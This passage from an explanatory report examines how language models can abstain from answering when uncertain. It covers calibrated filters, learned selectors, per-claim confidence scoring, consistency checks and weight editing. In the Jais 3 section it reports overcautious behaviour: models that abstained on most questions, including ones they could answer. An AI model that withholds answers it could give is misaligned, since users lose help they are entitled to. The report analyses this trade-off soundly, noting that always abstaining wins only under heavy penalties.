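Their simplest filter asks the model whether its own proposed answer is true. It takes z, the model's score for the word "True" minus its score for "False", and converts it into a probability:

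estimated chance of being right = σ(αz + β)

Here σ is the logistic function. The researchers set α and β from 500 questions with known answers, so that the estimates match how often the model is right. The system shows an answer only if the estimate is above the required confidence.

The learned selector works in the same way, except that the researchers first trained an adapter on 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong. The table shows the number of right and wrong answers per hundred questions, calculated from the published rates and averaged over required confidences of 65% and 85%. The training data included none of the questions in either set, but all of it came from TriviaQA.

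| Method | TriviaQA, right | TriviaQA, wrong | NQ-Open, right | NQ-Open, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that states the required confidence | 45.3 | 34.1 | 14.8 | 42.3 |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning versions | 21.5 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Simple filter | 15.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| Learned selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.1 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for the simple filter, and the error rate among those answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Both improvements came from about 11 more right answers per hundred questions, while the number of wrong answers stayed almost the same. Most of the gain occurred at the 85% level, where the filter let through only two of 2,000 answers.

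The reinforcement-learning results were inconclusive, because changes to the training recipe helped in some runs and hurt in others, and each run used only 504 questions. An earlier phase of the project supports Kalai and colleagues' argument more clearly. In that phase, Qwen3-14B scored 0.167 points per question higher on TriviaQA when its training penalised errors than when errors and abstentions both scored zero. The test also penalised errors, which favours the model trained with the penalty, but that is the relevant score for a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

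The selector didn't transfer well to NQ-Open, where 43% of the answers it showed were marked wrong and its average score was slightly below that of always abstaining. Some of these answers were marked wrong only because they didn't exactly match a listed answer. A person reviewed 150 responses from both sets and judged that 40 of those marked wrong were correct. After these corrections, the selector's score on NQ-Open was too close to zero to show whether it was better or worse than always abstaining.

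### A low hallucination rate with few answers

*Jais 3* (2026), a November report on six open models for Arabic and English, contains some of the highest abstention rates published so far. With high reasoning effort, the models abstained on 80% to 94% of the English SimpleQA-Verified questions they didn't get right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on fewer than 1% of those it didn't get right.

These rates do not show how many questions each model got right. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the largest Jais 3 model, which has 375 billion weights, per hundred questions. The figures are calculated from the published rates and F-scores with SimpleQA's usual formula.

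| | Jais 3, 375 billion weights | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | 72 |
| Wrong | 6 | 28 |
| Abstained | 91 | Fewer than 1 |
| Total score with a penalty of 1 | −3 | +45 |
| Total score with a penalty of 3 | −16 | −11 |
| Total score with a penalty of 9 | −54 | −176 |

The Jais model gave far fewer false answers than GPT-5.6 Sol, but about two thirds of the answers it gave were false. GPT-5.6 Sol scores higher than Jais until the penalty for a false answer is a little over three times the credit for a right one. When the penalty is three or more times the credit, always abstaining scores higher than either model.

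The Jais model also abstained on questions it could have answered. With low reasoning effort, all six models abstained on fewer than 3% of the questions they got wrong or left unanswered, and their F-scores rose because they attempted many more questions. The developers didn't isolate what made the model cautious. Their reinforcement learning covered instructions, mathematics, code and Arabic grammar, and they list no task that rewards abstaining, so the result isn't evidence that abstention training works.

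Abstention also varies greatly between tests. In the same comparison, Nemotron 3 Ultra abstained on 83% of the questions it didn't answer correctly in AA-Omniscience, but on only 3% of those in SimpleQA-Verified. For MiniMax-M3, the figures were 92% and 45%. AA-Omniscience's explicit instruction to abstain may explain much of the difference. If so, a good result on that test is weak evidence that a model will be cautious in ordinary use.

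### Confidence in a single link

All these methods give or withhold a whole answer, which suits a short question but not a biography. Suppose a biography of Marie Curie contains 20 links. The model is 99% sure of 19 of them and 50% sure that Becquerel supervised her doctorate. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole text is true is 0.99¹⁹ × 0.5, or about 41%. A system that required 75% confidence would withhold the whole biography. If it left out only the doubtful link, the chance would rise to 83%. To do that, it needs a separate confidence estimate for each link.

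Terven and colleagues' selector already provides such an estimate for the simplest case, a single triple. A question such as "Who supervised Marie Curie's doctorate?" supplies the subject and the relation, and the proposed answer supplies the object. To check a biography this way, software would have to split the text into claims, turn each one into a question and an answer, and score each pair. The researchers tested the selector only on short answers, and its weak results on NQ-Open suggest that it would need new training for this use.

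Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tests a method that needs only prompts. The model lists the pieces of information a question requires, gives each a confidence from 0 to 1, and answers only if the average confidence reaches a threshold. On 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, a threshold of 0.9 reduced wrong answers from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions, averaged over eleven models. The models still answered 87.6% of the questions.

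By the same figures, this caution reduced right answers by about 8 points and wrong ones by about 4, so the method is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least twice as much harm as a right answer does good. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues' policy for the Commit-Abstain Circuit mostly restored answers that models had needlessly withheld.

Averaging can also hide a doubtful link. If three pieces of information score 1.0 and the supervisor's name scores 0.6, the average is 0.9 and the model may answer. A stricter version of Şenol's method also requires the essential pieces to average at least 0.65 and each of them to reach 0.40. This example would fail those checks if the supervisor's name were the only essential piece, but would pass if another piece were essential too.

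Another way to find doubtful claims is to generate the text several times and compare the versions. Terven and colleagues describe SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies between sampled passages, and *semantic entropy*, which groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. If a model names Becquerel in one version and Lippmann in another, the disagreement shows that the link is doubtful, but comparing versions misses the error if the model names Becquerel every time.

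Consistent errors of this kind are common. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed the agreement check, as did about two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Overshadowing could easily produce such errors, because the common fact would displace the rare one in every version.

A detector could instead read the model's internal state as it writes each name, without waiting for a second version. Ferrando and colleagues' features for unfamiliar entities are one possible signal, most useful for catching invented people and works. They wouldn't flag Becquerel, because the name is familiar. Another of their features tends to precede wrong answers, which is closer to what is needed, but it is so unreliable that deleting every claim it flagged would remove many true ones.

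### Correcting one fact in the weights

Once someone has found a false link, developers can try to correct it in the model's weights. Editing methods typically change a small part of the network, often in the layers that add information about a subject, until the model gives the desired answer. An edit to correct Curie's supervisor would make "Lippmann" more probable than "Becquerel".

The same weights also help produce other facts, so an edit can damage answers that were correct, and the risk grows as edits accumulate. The correction may also be too narrow. A model edited to name Lippmann as Curie's supervisor might still leave her out when asked whose doctorates Lippmann supervised, or describe Becquerel's research when asked what her supervisor worked on. Developers therefore have to test related questions and unrelated facts after each change, as well as the sentence they corrected.

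Editing also requires a correct object to put in the triple. One is easy to find for Curie, but not for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely accused of murder. There is no real crime or sentence to replace the invented ones, so the correction would have to teach the model to say that it doesn't know.
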